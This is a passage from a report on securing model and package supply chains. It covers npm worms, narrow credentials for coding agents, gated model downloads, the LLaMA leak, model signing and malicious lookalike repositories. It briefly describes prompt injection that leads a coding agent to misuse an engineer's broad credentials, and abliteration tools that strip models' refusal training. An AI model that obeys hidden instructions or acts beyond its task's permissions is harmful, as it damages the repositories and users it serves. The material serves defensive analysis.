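4. If it has found a working npm token, it adds itself to other packages that the token's owner can change and publishes new versions.
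5. Users of those packages install the new versions, and the cycle begins again.

With a single stored token, the worm could turn a user of one package into a distributor of several, without phishing each victim or breaking a login. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) warned that the worm might have led to an endless series of attacks because it could steal secrets other than npm tokens. A developer who builds a web page for a model may well have npm and Hugging Face tokens on the same laptop, so a JavaScript worm can threaten model repositories too.

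| Wave | Reported size |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | At least 187 packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike |
| November 21–24, 2025 | Between 492 and 1,000 packages, over 350 maintainers' accounts and more than 25,000 GitHub repositories |
| May 19, 2026 | 637 malicious versions of 317 packages, all from one account |

Estimates of the November wave's size vary. BeyondMachines' *Massive npm supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* gives a range, while Breached.Company's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* puts the number of packages above 800 and is the source for the GitHub repositories. It also reports that this version could wipe a developer's files. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, tracked two further npm campaigns in April 2026, one of which carried the worm's name.

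npm removed the infected packages in September 2025, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert. After the May 2026 wave, npm reset tokens on a large scale. A mass reset stops stolen tokens even when their owners don't know about the theft, which warnings to individual owners can't do. It also breaks the builds of every maintainer who relied on one.

Trusted publishing had been available on npm for six weeks when the worm first appeared. It could not protect maintainers who had not set it up, or who had set it up but left their old tokens active. Even when a package has a trusted publisher, npm still lets tokens, including stolen ones, publish it unless the maintainer turns on a setting that disallows them.

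However, the worm of May 2026 also stole GitHub tokens and keys for cloud services. A thief with a GitHub token that can change the code may be able to start the trusted workflow and publish through it. Moving from npm tokens to trusted publishing therefore makes the security of the GitHub repository more important. Staged publishing also blocks this attack, because neither an npm token nor a GitHub token is enough to approve a release. Further waves of attacks seem likely until most widely used packages require that approval or something like it.

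### Giving coding agents their own credentials

A coding agent is an AI program that edits code, runs commands and submits changes at a developer's request. Many agents do this with somebody else's credentials. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Other organisations let an agent use the credentials of the person it works for.

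Suppose an engineer can change 40 repositories and asks an agent to fix a bug in one. If the agent uses her credentials, it can change all 40. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a file the agent reads (prompt injection) and the agent follows them, it can do as much harm as someone who has taken over her account. The logs will show her name next to the changes. Stopping the agent will also require cancelling her credentials, which interrupts her own work.

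An agent with its own credential can have narrower permissions:

agent's permissions = engineer's permissions ∩ what the task needs,

where ∩ means the permissions that appear in both. In the example, this leaves one repository out of 40. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the same rule applies again, and the second agent can have at most what the first one had. Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation.

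A workload identity shows which running program is making a request, and a delegated identity shows whom the program is acting for. A repository needs to record both so that an investigator can tell which job changed a file, who asked for the change, and whether an engineer made it herself or her agent did.

One valid objection is that an identity doesn't reveal what an agent will do. The same model can respond differently to the same request, and an agent tricked by hidden instructions still has a valid credential. This is the main reason to keep permissions narrow. Another objection is that companies already have too many machine identities to supervise, and Hugging Face's shared system credential illustrates the danger of adding more. Credentials that expire when the task ends reduce this problem because nobody has to remember to delete them.

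Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for agents need to be redesigned from first principles. OAuth, the standard that lets a program act for a person with limited permissions, works well when one person authorises one program. But no standard in general use lets a site verify a longer chain, in which one agent authorises a second and the second authorises a third.

Existing tools are enough for most work on repositories, because an engineer who asks one agent to change one project needs only a single step of delegation. An agent in a build service can use a workload identity. On a laptop, it can use a fine-grained token for one repository, which the engineer deletes afterwards. A company that runs agents for its staff can use Hugging Face's token exchange for organisations, which issues short-lived tokens with limited permissions on behalf of members. Longer chains of delegation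 remain a problem, and until a site can verify them, the safest course is to give the last agent a narrow credential directly.

Giving agents their own accounts can weaken the rule, used by many projects, that someone other than the author must approve a change. If an agent submits a change under the name of the engineer who started it, she can't approve it herself, so a colleague has to look at it. If the agent submits it from its own account, she may count as the second person, even though no other human has seen the change. Projects that give agents their own accounts should therefore treat whoever started the agent as an author of its changes.

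## Gated downloads of model weights

A hub uses tokens and workload identities to determine whose permissions a program is using. Some models are gated, which means a person must get permission before they or their programs can download the files. The publisher of a gated model can see who requests access and can refuse them, neither of which is possible with an ordinary public model.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

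Users must log in and request access in a browser. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, they agree to share their username and email address with the model's authors. The authors can add conditions and further questions, which the user answers by typing text, ticking a box, or choosing a date, a country or an item from a list. In the documentation's sample form, users give their company, country and intended use, and promise not to use the model commercially.

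By default, Hugging Face automatically approves every request for access to a gated model, so users get access as soon as they submit the form. If the model's authors choose manual approval, users wait until an author, or a script that applies the authors' rules, accepts their request. Once approved, users can download the weights from their programs with one of their own access tokens.

Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not to organisations, so a laboratory with 20 researchers has to send 20 requests. A researcher approved because of her employer also keeps her access when she changes jobs, unless the model's publisher finds out and withdraws it. Paying organisations can group their models so that one request covers all of them. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that approval then extends to models the organisation adds later. Approving a student for a small model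 may therefore also give him access to a much more capable one added next year.

A model's authors can download a list of everyone who has requested access, with each person's username, full name on the hub, email address, and the times of the request and the decision. They can change a decision at any time without notice, even if the approval was automatic.

| Authors' decision | Effect on the user |
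|---|---|
| Accept | Can download the files |
| Cancel an approval | Loses access and goes back into the queue |
| Reset | Loses access, receives an email and may apply again |
| Reject | Loses access and can't apply again |

None of these decisions affects files that the user has already downloaded.

### What an approved request proves

An approved request proves that somebody controls a Hugging Face account, but not that the answers on the form are true. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, point out that hubs do not verify the contact details users give, and suggest that such gates could be seen as "friction theatre" more than as a real barrier to abuse.

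An author can ask for better evidence, but then has to check it. *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, a sample page on Hugging Face, requires applicants to have a certificate from CITI, a provider of research ethics training, and to enter a link to it. The form accepts any text in the link field, so the author can catch a false answer only by opening the link and comparing the name on the certificate with the applicant's.

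Location is the one thing Hugging Face checks itself. Authors whose licence forbids distribution in the European Union can block users there, and Hugging Face determines each user's location from their IP address. The address shows where a connection reaches the internet, which is not always where the user lives or works. A Canadian on holiday in Paris would be blocked, and a Parisian could avoid the block with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country.

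An access form cannot establish what someone will do with a model. Hugging Face faced this problem in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board. The company's chief executive at first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that made it easy to try, but the company then blocked access completely. Gorwa and Veale quote the staff's later explanation that the company could not find a licensing or gating mechanism that would ensure people used the model only for research.

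### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA to selected researchers and said it would approve access case by case, CyberScoop reported. The licence allowed only research use. Approved researchers received a download link by email. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), whose experiments used one of the models, describes the link as a presigned URL, a web address with a temporary permission built in.

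On March 3, someone posted a torrent of Meta's LLaMA weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets users download a file from one another's computers instead of a central server. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* notes that this was a week after Meta had begun taking requests for access. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Fortune (2023) cited the news site Vice, which described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Fortune also reported that Meta would continue its open research.

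US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in June 2023 to demand an explanation for the leak. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, they complained that the company's vetting appeared "to have been minimal". Their criticism is fair, but better vetting might only have delayed the leak, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of approved users.

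Suppose each approved user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of republishing the weights. With ten users, the chance of a leak is about 1%. With 1,000 users it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is more than 99%. Better vetting lowers the chance for each user, but a publisher would have to lower it to an unrealistic level to keep a leak unlikely among thousands of researchers.

Some developers tried to respect Meta's gate. The makers of Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, wanted to share their improvements without republishing Meta's weights, so they released only the difference between the two models:

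W(Vicuna) = W(LLaMA) + Δ,

where W stands for a model's weights and Δ for the published difference. The difference was useless alone, so users had to obtain LLaMA themselves and add the two together. The addition works equally well with a leaked copy.

### The email list for Llama 2

Meta released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 for both research and commercial use. Users had to comply with a licence and an acceptable use policy, according to *Llama 2* (2023). To download the model from Hugging Face, they first had to request access on Meta's website. Gorwa and Veale write that Hugging Face then admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list that Meta supplied and updated.

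The list let Meta do its own screening while Hugging Face delivered the files. An applicant had to control the email address that Meta had approved, which is slightly harder than filling in a form but still weak evidence of identity. Since Meta now welcomed businesses as well as researchers, the list's main purpose was probably to record who had accepted the licence.

### How developers gate their models now

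Gated models account for a small share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most popular models on Hugging Face, which made up about half of all downloads. In the first eight months of 2025, models that only required users to accept conditions received 2.4% of downloads, and models that also required them to share information received 1.2%. The paper concludes that gating is increasing, but the share for models that only required acceptance rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024 before falling in 2025.

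Leading developers set different conditions for downloading their model weights. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) lists the access rules for the 22 models its authors used in June 2026. Anyone could download Alibaba's Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral's 7B model without asking permission. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 and Google's Gemma 2 and MedGemma required users to accept a custom licence, as did medical models that other developers had built from Llama or Gemma. Users also had to request access to several of these models.

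Google has since adopted a more permissive licence. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as are Qwen 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Ministral 3. A publisher can still put an Apache-licensed model behind a form. But the licence lets anyone who has the files republish them without one, so the publisher would have no legal basis for demanding that others gate their copies.

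Meta's custom Llama licence also allows redistribution, on conditions such as crediting Llama, so an ungated copy of a gated Llama model can be lawful. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a Hugging Face forum thread about a long wait for access to several Llama models, another user recommends looking for ungated copies, such as those from unsloth, a group that publishes adapted versions of popular models.

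No one seems to have published a count of ungated copies of gated models, though repackaged models in general are very popular. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22% of recent downloads. A repackaged version of a small Llama model was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025.

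### Refusals and delays

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) classified user discussions on the Hugging Face pages of 38 models. For general language models, access requests were the most common topic, with 69 threads, most of them about Llama. Users complained of unexplained refusals and unpredictable waits. One wrote that approval normally took less than two hours but that his request for Llama 4 was still pending after three days. Another thought Meta had rejected him either for his name or for calling himself an independent researcher.

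These threads don't show how often publishers refuse people, because users whose requests are approved have no reason to post. Seven of the 21 general language models in the study were also based on Llama, which partly explains why it dominates. But the complaints do show a flaw in the process, which is that rejected users can't apply again. They have to find another way to reach the publisher, and many post on the model's public page.

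Several such appeals concern SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, Meta's models for picking out objects in images. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, zrcml123 reports being refused although he had not knowingly submitted a full application. landrock0720, an independent researcher who wanted to label pictures of industrial materials, appealed in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart gives an affiliation with China's Harbin Institute of Technology. The United States has restricted exports to the institute since 2020, which may explain that refusal, but Meta's reason is not public.

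Decisions can also be inconsistent. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user says Meta's website gave him access to a model he could not get on Hugging Face. If Meta made both decisions, as a reply in the thread assumes, the refusal did not keep the model from him, because he already had access to it.

### Stronger gates

A publisher can ask for evidence that is harder to fake.

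| Gate | What it establishes | How an unsuitable person could still get the files |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | He controls an account | Fill in the form |
| Manual approval | A reviewer found his answers plausible | Invent plausible answers |
| Publisher's email list | He controls an address the publisher approved | Apply to the publisher with false details |
| Institutional sign-off | A named institution vouches for him | Work there and hide his purpose |
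| Document check | His legal name | Use his real name, or a good forgery |

For ordinary research models, institutional sign-off is probably the most useful of these. It brings in someone who knows the applicant and whose employer has a reputation to protect. The US National Institutes of Health uses this method for sensitive genetic data. An official at the researcher's institution must sign the application, and a committee checks that the project fits the conditions attached to the data. Independent researchers and people at small companies often have nobody to sign for them, so publishers who rely on this method need another route for them.

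A document check ties the download to a legal name, but such checks can make errors and create a risk of leaked passports. Hugging Face's gate has no built-in document check, so a publisher would have to use an outside service and then accept the verified accounts on Hugging Face, as Meta did with its email list. Gorwa and Veale doubt that small developers would have the resources or motivation to do this. Knowing someone's name also doesn't establish whether they are competent or honest. If the publisher only needs to know that someone is a qualified researcher, a digital credential that proves this without revealing their name would be less intrusive.

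*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes keeping most models open and letting only researchers with verified credentials download the few that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Biological models are the most obvious candidates, because some of the knowledge that helps design a vaccine could also help make a pathogen more dangerous. Under a managed access scheme, a reviewer would look at the applicant's institution, planned experiments and laboratory safety arrangements. The reviewer could then grant access to the weights or, for the most sensitive models, only to a server where the researcher can run them.

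In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It gave the weights only to academics who applied, for non-commercial use, and forbade them to share the files. The motive was at least partly commercial. Within weeks, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model for which they reported similar accuracy. This made AlphaFold 3's main capability freely available without a leak. Gating a biological model therefore delays access to its capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the model is to rebuild.

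An identity check stays useful for longer when a model is hosted, because the weights remain on the developer's servers and the user only sends requests. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its most advanced models through its API. If a verified customer abuses a model, OpenAI can close the account and end the customer's access immediately. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) also contrasts hosted access with downloads. It calls gating downloads technically unreliable, because researchers share files and login details with colleagues, but still considers it a barrier to spreading the model.

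### Mirrors and models without safeguards

A publisher who finds an unauthorised copy on a hub can ask the hub to remove it. Some people keep copies elsewhere, called mirrors, so that the model stays available after a removal. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises torrents of models from Hugging Face that "can never be taken down". The site also publishes each file's fingerprint, so users can check that a copy matches the original.

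The claim of permanence is exaggerated. A torrent works only while someone's computer is sharing the file, and most of the popular models on the site's front page had between one and nine computers sharing them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a 765-gigabyte download, had one. If that computer's owner switches it off, the torrent stops working unless someone else has a full copy to share. According to the site, it lists models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. Anyone may legally copy these models, so the site is weak evidence about what happens to gated ones. The LLaMA torrent is much better evidence that people will share gated models too.

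Users can also alter a downloaded model and publish the result. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this training. One technique, abliteration, finds the pattern in the model's internal calculations that leads to a refusal and suppresses it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, reduced the work to a single command. The number of such models appearing each month rose from about 89 before its release to about 338 afterwards.

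These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its decisions by hand. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate count: in July 2026, the hub had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

Meta's gate does not seem to have kept people from altering and redistributing Llama models. Based on 10a Labs' percentages, Llama models make up roughly 30% of the altered models and copies, about the same share as Alibaba's Qwen models, which users can generally download without requesting access. The two families differ in age and popularity, so this comparison doesn't prove that the gate had no effect. But if the gate had stopped many people from altering Llama models, Llama's share should have been noticeably lower than Qwen's.

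Removing a single altered model achieves little if others have already copied it. The hub could do more by acting against the accounts that make the copies, because three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions. One of the three, which had published 936 compressed versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says other people's copies of that account's models still exist but does not say how many.

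Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for attacking computer systems, but an altered model that answers every question may have other uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 model without safeguards, behind a gate that required users to accept conditions. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only the first. Attackers will accept any conditions, so the gate gives the public almost no protection.

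### When a gate is worth its costs

Gates can still reduce harm by making models less convenient to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the stripped model to everybody. The same reasoning supports gates, because many people who would misuse a model on impulse won't bother to apply for it, and some will hesitate to give an email address traceable to them.

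After a leak, the record of applicants shows the publisher who had access, but if all approved users received identical files, the leaked copy doesn't show which of them was responsible. The record helps more when a user misuses the model openly, because the publisher can prove that the user accepted the licence and can revoke their access to later versions. But proof of a breach doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, despite a licence that explicitly bans it, as a sign that legal terms offer little protection once the weights are public.

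Gating mainly burdens honest users, since a dishonest one can lie on the form or find a copy elsewhere. People in some countries can't get access at all, and a document check would exclude people without accepted identity documents. Delay can also hurt defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, the commercial hosted models it tried first refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so it used a model on its own servers. Hugging Face recommended that other security teams keep such a model ready. A team that waits until an attack to request a gated model may not get it in time.

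Gates also give model owners information about researchers. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* confirms that the hub stores applicants' contact details in a database and lets the owners download them. If the form asks for an employer and a purpose, a company can learn which competitors are studying its model and why. A researcher who wants to test a model for dangerous faults has to identify herself to its maker, who can refuse her or later block her without notice. She can keep the copy she tested, but she may not be able to obtain the next version.

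These objections are decisive for a general-purpose model that is no more capable than freely available ones. Someone with bad intentions can use another model, so manual approval takes up honest users' time and prevents very little misuse. If the publisher needs a record that users accepted the licence, automatic approval with no extra questions is enough.

The case for a gate is much stronger when a model can do something dangerous that no open model can, and only a few hundred people have a good reason to use it. A specialised biological model may meet both conditions. With so few users, the publisher can check each application properly, and a leak is much less likely than it was for LLaMA. The publisher should also give reasons for refusals and allow appeals, since a mistaken refusal may block legitimate research that no other model can support. But if a single leaked copy could help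 someone cause mass casualties, the developer should not release the weights even to a few hundred people. It should keep them on its own servers, where it still has to protect them from theft.

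## Signatures that show who published a model

A gate helps a publisher decide who may download a model, but users also need to know who published the files they downloaded, especially if the files came from a mirror or a colleague. A digital signature can show this wherever the files have been, because the user checks it against the files and doesn't have to trust the site that supplied them.

### One signature for many files

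Model signing starts with a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same result, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A hash doesn't show who made a file. Someone who replaces a file on a mirror can also replace the hash listed beside it. The publisher can prevent this by signing the hash with a private key.

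A large model consists of many files, and an attacker could combine separately signed files from different versions. The publisher therefore signs all of them together through a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash. For n files,

M = {(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))}

s = Sign(private key, M).

1. The publisher's program hashes every file and writes the manifest, M.
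2. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
3. The user downloads the model and the signature file.
4. The user's program checks the signature, s, with the publisher's public key. If it is valid, the manifest is the one the publisher signed.
5. The program hashes each downloaded file and compares the result with the manifest.
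6. It loads the model only if everything matches.

Changing one byte of a file changes its whole hash. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. An attacker who changes one byte in a ten-gigabyte file of weights also changes its hash, so step 5 fails.

| Attacker's change | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Alters one byte of one file | The file's hash doesn't match the manifest |
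| Alters the file and corrects its hash in the manifest | The file matches, but the signature is no longer valid |
| Adds a file of code | Every listed file matches, so the program must also reject unlisted files |
| Alters the files and signs them himself | The signature is valid but belongs to someone else |
| Supplies an old version with a known flaw | Everything matches, because the publisher really did sign it |

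The fourth attack works on users who check only that a signature is valid. They also have to know whose signature to expect.

### Long-lived keys

The traditional tool for signing is GPG, a free encryption program. The signer creates a key pair, publishes the public key and may sign with the private key for years. Hugging Face marks commits (recorded sets of changes) that carry a GPG signature, which is useful because Git lets anyone enter any name as a commit's author. Jiang and colleagues warn that without signatures, an attacker can make changes under a maintainer's name, and a maintainer can deny changes she made.

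GPG has two weaknesses. The signer has to keep the private key safe for years, since a thief who copies it can sign files without the signer's knowledge. Users also have to find the right public key, which is often hard. PyPI stopped accepting GPG signatures in 2023, after an audit found that about 30% of the keys used in the previous three years were not on the main public key servers, so users could not easily check signatures made with them.

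### Signing with Sigstore

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived signing key with one that lasts a few minutes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) outlines its main parts: a login, a certificate and a public log.

1. Her program creates a new key pair.
2. She logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. A build job presents its workload identity instead.
3. Sigstore's certificate service issues a certificate that links the public key to her email address, or to the workflow. It expires after ten minutes.
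4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. The program enters the event in a transparency log, a public record to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. The entry shows that she signed while the certificate was valid.
6. Months later, a user checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the identity is the one he expected.

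The log resists tampering because it stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash is left. If the log's operator changes an old entry, the root changes, and anyone who saved an earlier root can detect it. A program can confirm that an entry is in a log of N entries with about log₂ N hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

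| | GPG key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer has to protect | A private key, for years | The account or workflow she signs with |
| What the user has to know | Her public key | Her email address or workflow, and the login provider |
| What a thief can do | Sign in her name without leaving a public trace | Sign in her name, but each signature appears in the log |
| What a new owner of her email domain can do | Nothing, without the old key | Possibly obtain certificates for her address |

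Signing with Sigstore is as secure as the login behind it. A maintainer gains a lot by signing through an account protected by a passkey. If the account instead accepts one-time codes that a phishing page can relay, an attacker who phishes her login can also sign as her. The last row of the table shows an advantage of GPG for projects whose domains may lapse.

### Email addresses in a public log

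Anyone who signs through Sigstore's public service with a personal account publishes her email address and the time of each signature in a log. She can't withdraw them later, because removing an entry would break the record. Phishers, who already target maintainers by email, can use the log as a list of software publishers. The log also shows when people work, and can link a pseudonymous developer to an address she uses elsewhere.

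A maintainer can search the public log for signatures that she didn't make. If a thief uses her account to sign an altered model, the signature appears there even if he gives the model to only one victim. But the log doesn't show which entries are fraudulent, so someone who knows what she has signed has to check it, and users may already have loaded the model by then.

Most publishers can use the public log to detect misuse without giving up their privacy. A workflow's certificate contains the workflow's address instead of a personal email, and a lone developer can open a separate account for signing. Companies also have a reason to keep unreleased models out of the public log, because an entry could reveal that a new model exists. A private Sigstore service avoids this, but outsiders can then no longer spot misuse. For a model that many people download, signing from a workflow and recording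 the signature in the public log seems clearly worthwhile.

### The OpenSSF standard

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has produced a signing tool and a standard format for model signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format in June. A single signature in this format covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets of any size. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company's certificates or a plain key pair, so they don't have to change how they manage keys.

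To check a Sigstore signature, the user has to tell the tool which identity and login provider to expect. This lets the tool reject signatures that attackers make with their own accounts. But the user has to find out the right identity first, ideally from the publisher's own website rather than the repository being checked.

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company using the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. It also signs agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents (NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*). HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the signing project, says Google's Kaggle, another model hub, is adopting the format too.

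Users may not check a model's signature even when its publisher provides one. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, which catches damaged files. Checking the signature is a separate step that requires the user to install two tools, and NVIDIA has not published how many users do it.

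### How few publishers signed

Jiang and colleagues copied Hugging Face's repositories in August 2022 and found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 (0.21%). Organisations could also verify their identity by showing that they controlled a web domain, but only 199 of 6,243 (3.2%) had done so. Only two of those 199 had a repository with signed commits.

The hub has grown to more than two million models since these figures were collected, and there seems to be no newer count to show whether the share of signed models has risen. Signatures in the OpenSSF format are separate files, so a count of signed commits would miss them.

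*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) compared Hugging Face with PyPI, Docker Hub and Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Signing was almost universal on Maven Central, which requires it, and rare on the other three. Registry policy had the largest effect on signing rates over time, while news of attacks and new engineering standards had little effect. Good tools improved the quality of signatures, and maintainers who began to sign usually continued.

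The OpenSSF format is a new standard with better tools, so on this evidence it should lead to more valid signatures but not to many more people signing. Hubs could get more people to sign. Hugging Face, for example, could use trusted publishing to sign uploads from registered workflows by default, with no keys for the publisher to manage. Requiring everyone to sign would be harder to justify, because a signature on a student's experiment protects hardly anyone.

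### Checking a model as it loads

A user who checks a model only after downloading it won't notice if someone later alters it on his disk. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner. To catch an insider like this, a company would have to check its models every time it loads them.

Hashing a large model takes time. Gan and Ghodsi tested GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.6 billion parameters that took up 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, hashing the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would take about 38 minutes. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, so the main processor never handles them.

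Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, does the hashing on the GPU. An ordinary hash function works through a file from start to finish, so it can't take advantage of a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at the same time and combines the hashes in pairs, in a Merkle tree, until one remains. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so this takes about 20 rounds.

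| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of hashing, best case (GPT2-XL with the SHA3 function) | 269 times the ordinary processor's |
| Speed of hashing with SHA-256, same GPU | At most 30 times |
| Extra memory for GPT2-XL, simplest version | 8.6 gigabytes, as much as the model itself |
| Extra memory for GPT2-XL, most efficient version | 54 megabytes |
| Time to sign, with one hash for the whole model | About 9 milliseconds |

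The SHA-256 figure is more useful because signing tools commonly use that function and modern processors have special circuits for it. The comparison also uses a program that hashes the model as one long stream. A manifest lists each file separately, so a program could hash many files at once on the 64-core processor that Gan and Ghodsi used, which would shrink the GPU's advantage.

Sentry checks the weights where the GPU will use them, which leaves an attacker little opportunity to swap them between the check and the use. The diffusers flaws described earlier arose from such a gap. But Sentry hashes only the weights, so custom code in the repository needs a separate check. It also works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model it was tested on was very small by current standards. Results might differ for models spread across dozens of GPUs.

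Datasets are harder to check because training programs shuffle them and mix data from several suppliers. Sentry uses a hash that doesn't depend on order. For two separate sets of examples, A and B,

LtHash(A ∪ B) = LtHash(A) + LtHash(B),

where the addition discards any overflow. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier as the examples arrive and compares it with the supplier's signed total at the end. In small batches, checking took 13% of the processing time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on the ordinary processor.

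However, Sentry can't compare the totals until it has processed all the data. If someone has poisoned an example, the model has already trained on it by the time the check fails. The developer then has to discard the model or go back to an earlier copy, which is expensive but much better than releasing a poisoned model.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its repository on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). Within weeks, someone published an imitation at Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

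HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the attack, in which an imitation repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat, or loader.py on Mac or Linux.

The loader first printed fake training output to look legitimate. It then called a function named _verify_checksum_integrity, which a hurried reader would mistake for a safety check. The function stopped verifying secure web connections, fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. On other systems, the attack failed silently.

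The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same loader in six repositories from another account, some of them named after DeepSeek and Qwen models. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it.

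A verified badge would have helped only users who looked for one. The attacker didn't control OpenAI's domain, so he couldn't have verified the account as OpenAI's. But if verification is still as rare as it was in 2022, users can't treat a missing badge as a warning, because most honest organisations lack one too. He could also have bought a domain for "Open-OSS" and used it to verify the account.

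Signatures have the same limit. A program set to accept only files signed by OpenAI would have rejected the imitation, provided OpenAI signed the original, but a program that accepted any valid signature would have accepted the imitation if the attacker had signed the files. Because the malware was on another website, the attacker could also replace it at any time without changing a signed file.

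The victims also had to run the loader themselves, so the check would have had to happen before they followed the instructions. Hugging Face was better placed to stop this attack than its users. A new account that copies a famous company's description and collects hundreds of likes from similarly named accounts is suspicious, and Hugging Face can see these signs before it puts a repository on its trending list.

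### Abandoned names

An attacker can sometimes publish under an organisation's real name instead of a lookalike. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. An attacker who does so can upload a malicious model under the old address, and programs that request the original model by name will download the malicious one.

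The danger is hardest to notice after a company moves its models to a new account, for example because another company bought it. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody updates them. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no error at any point.

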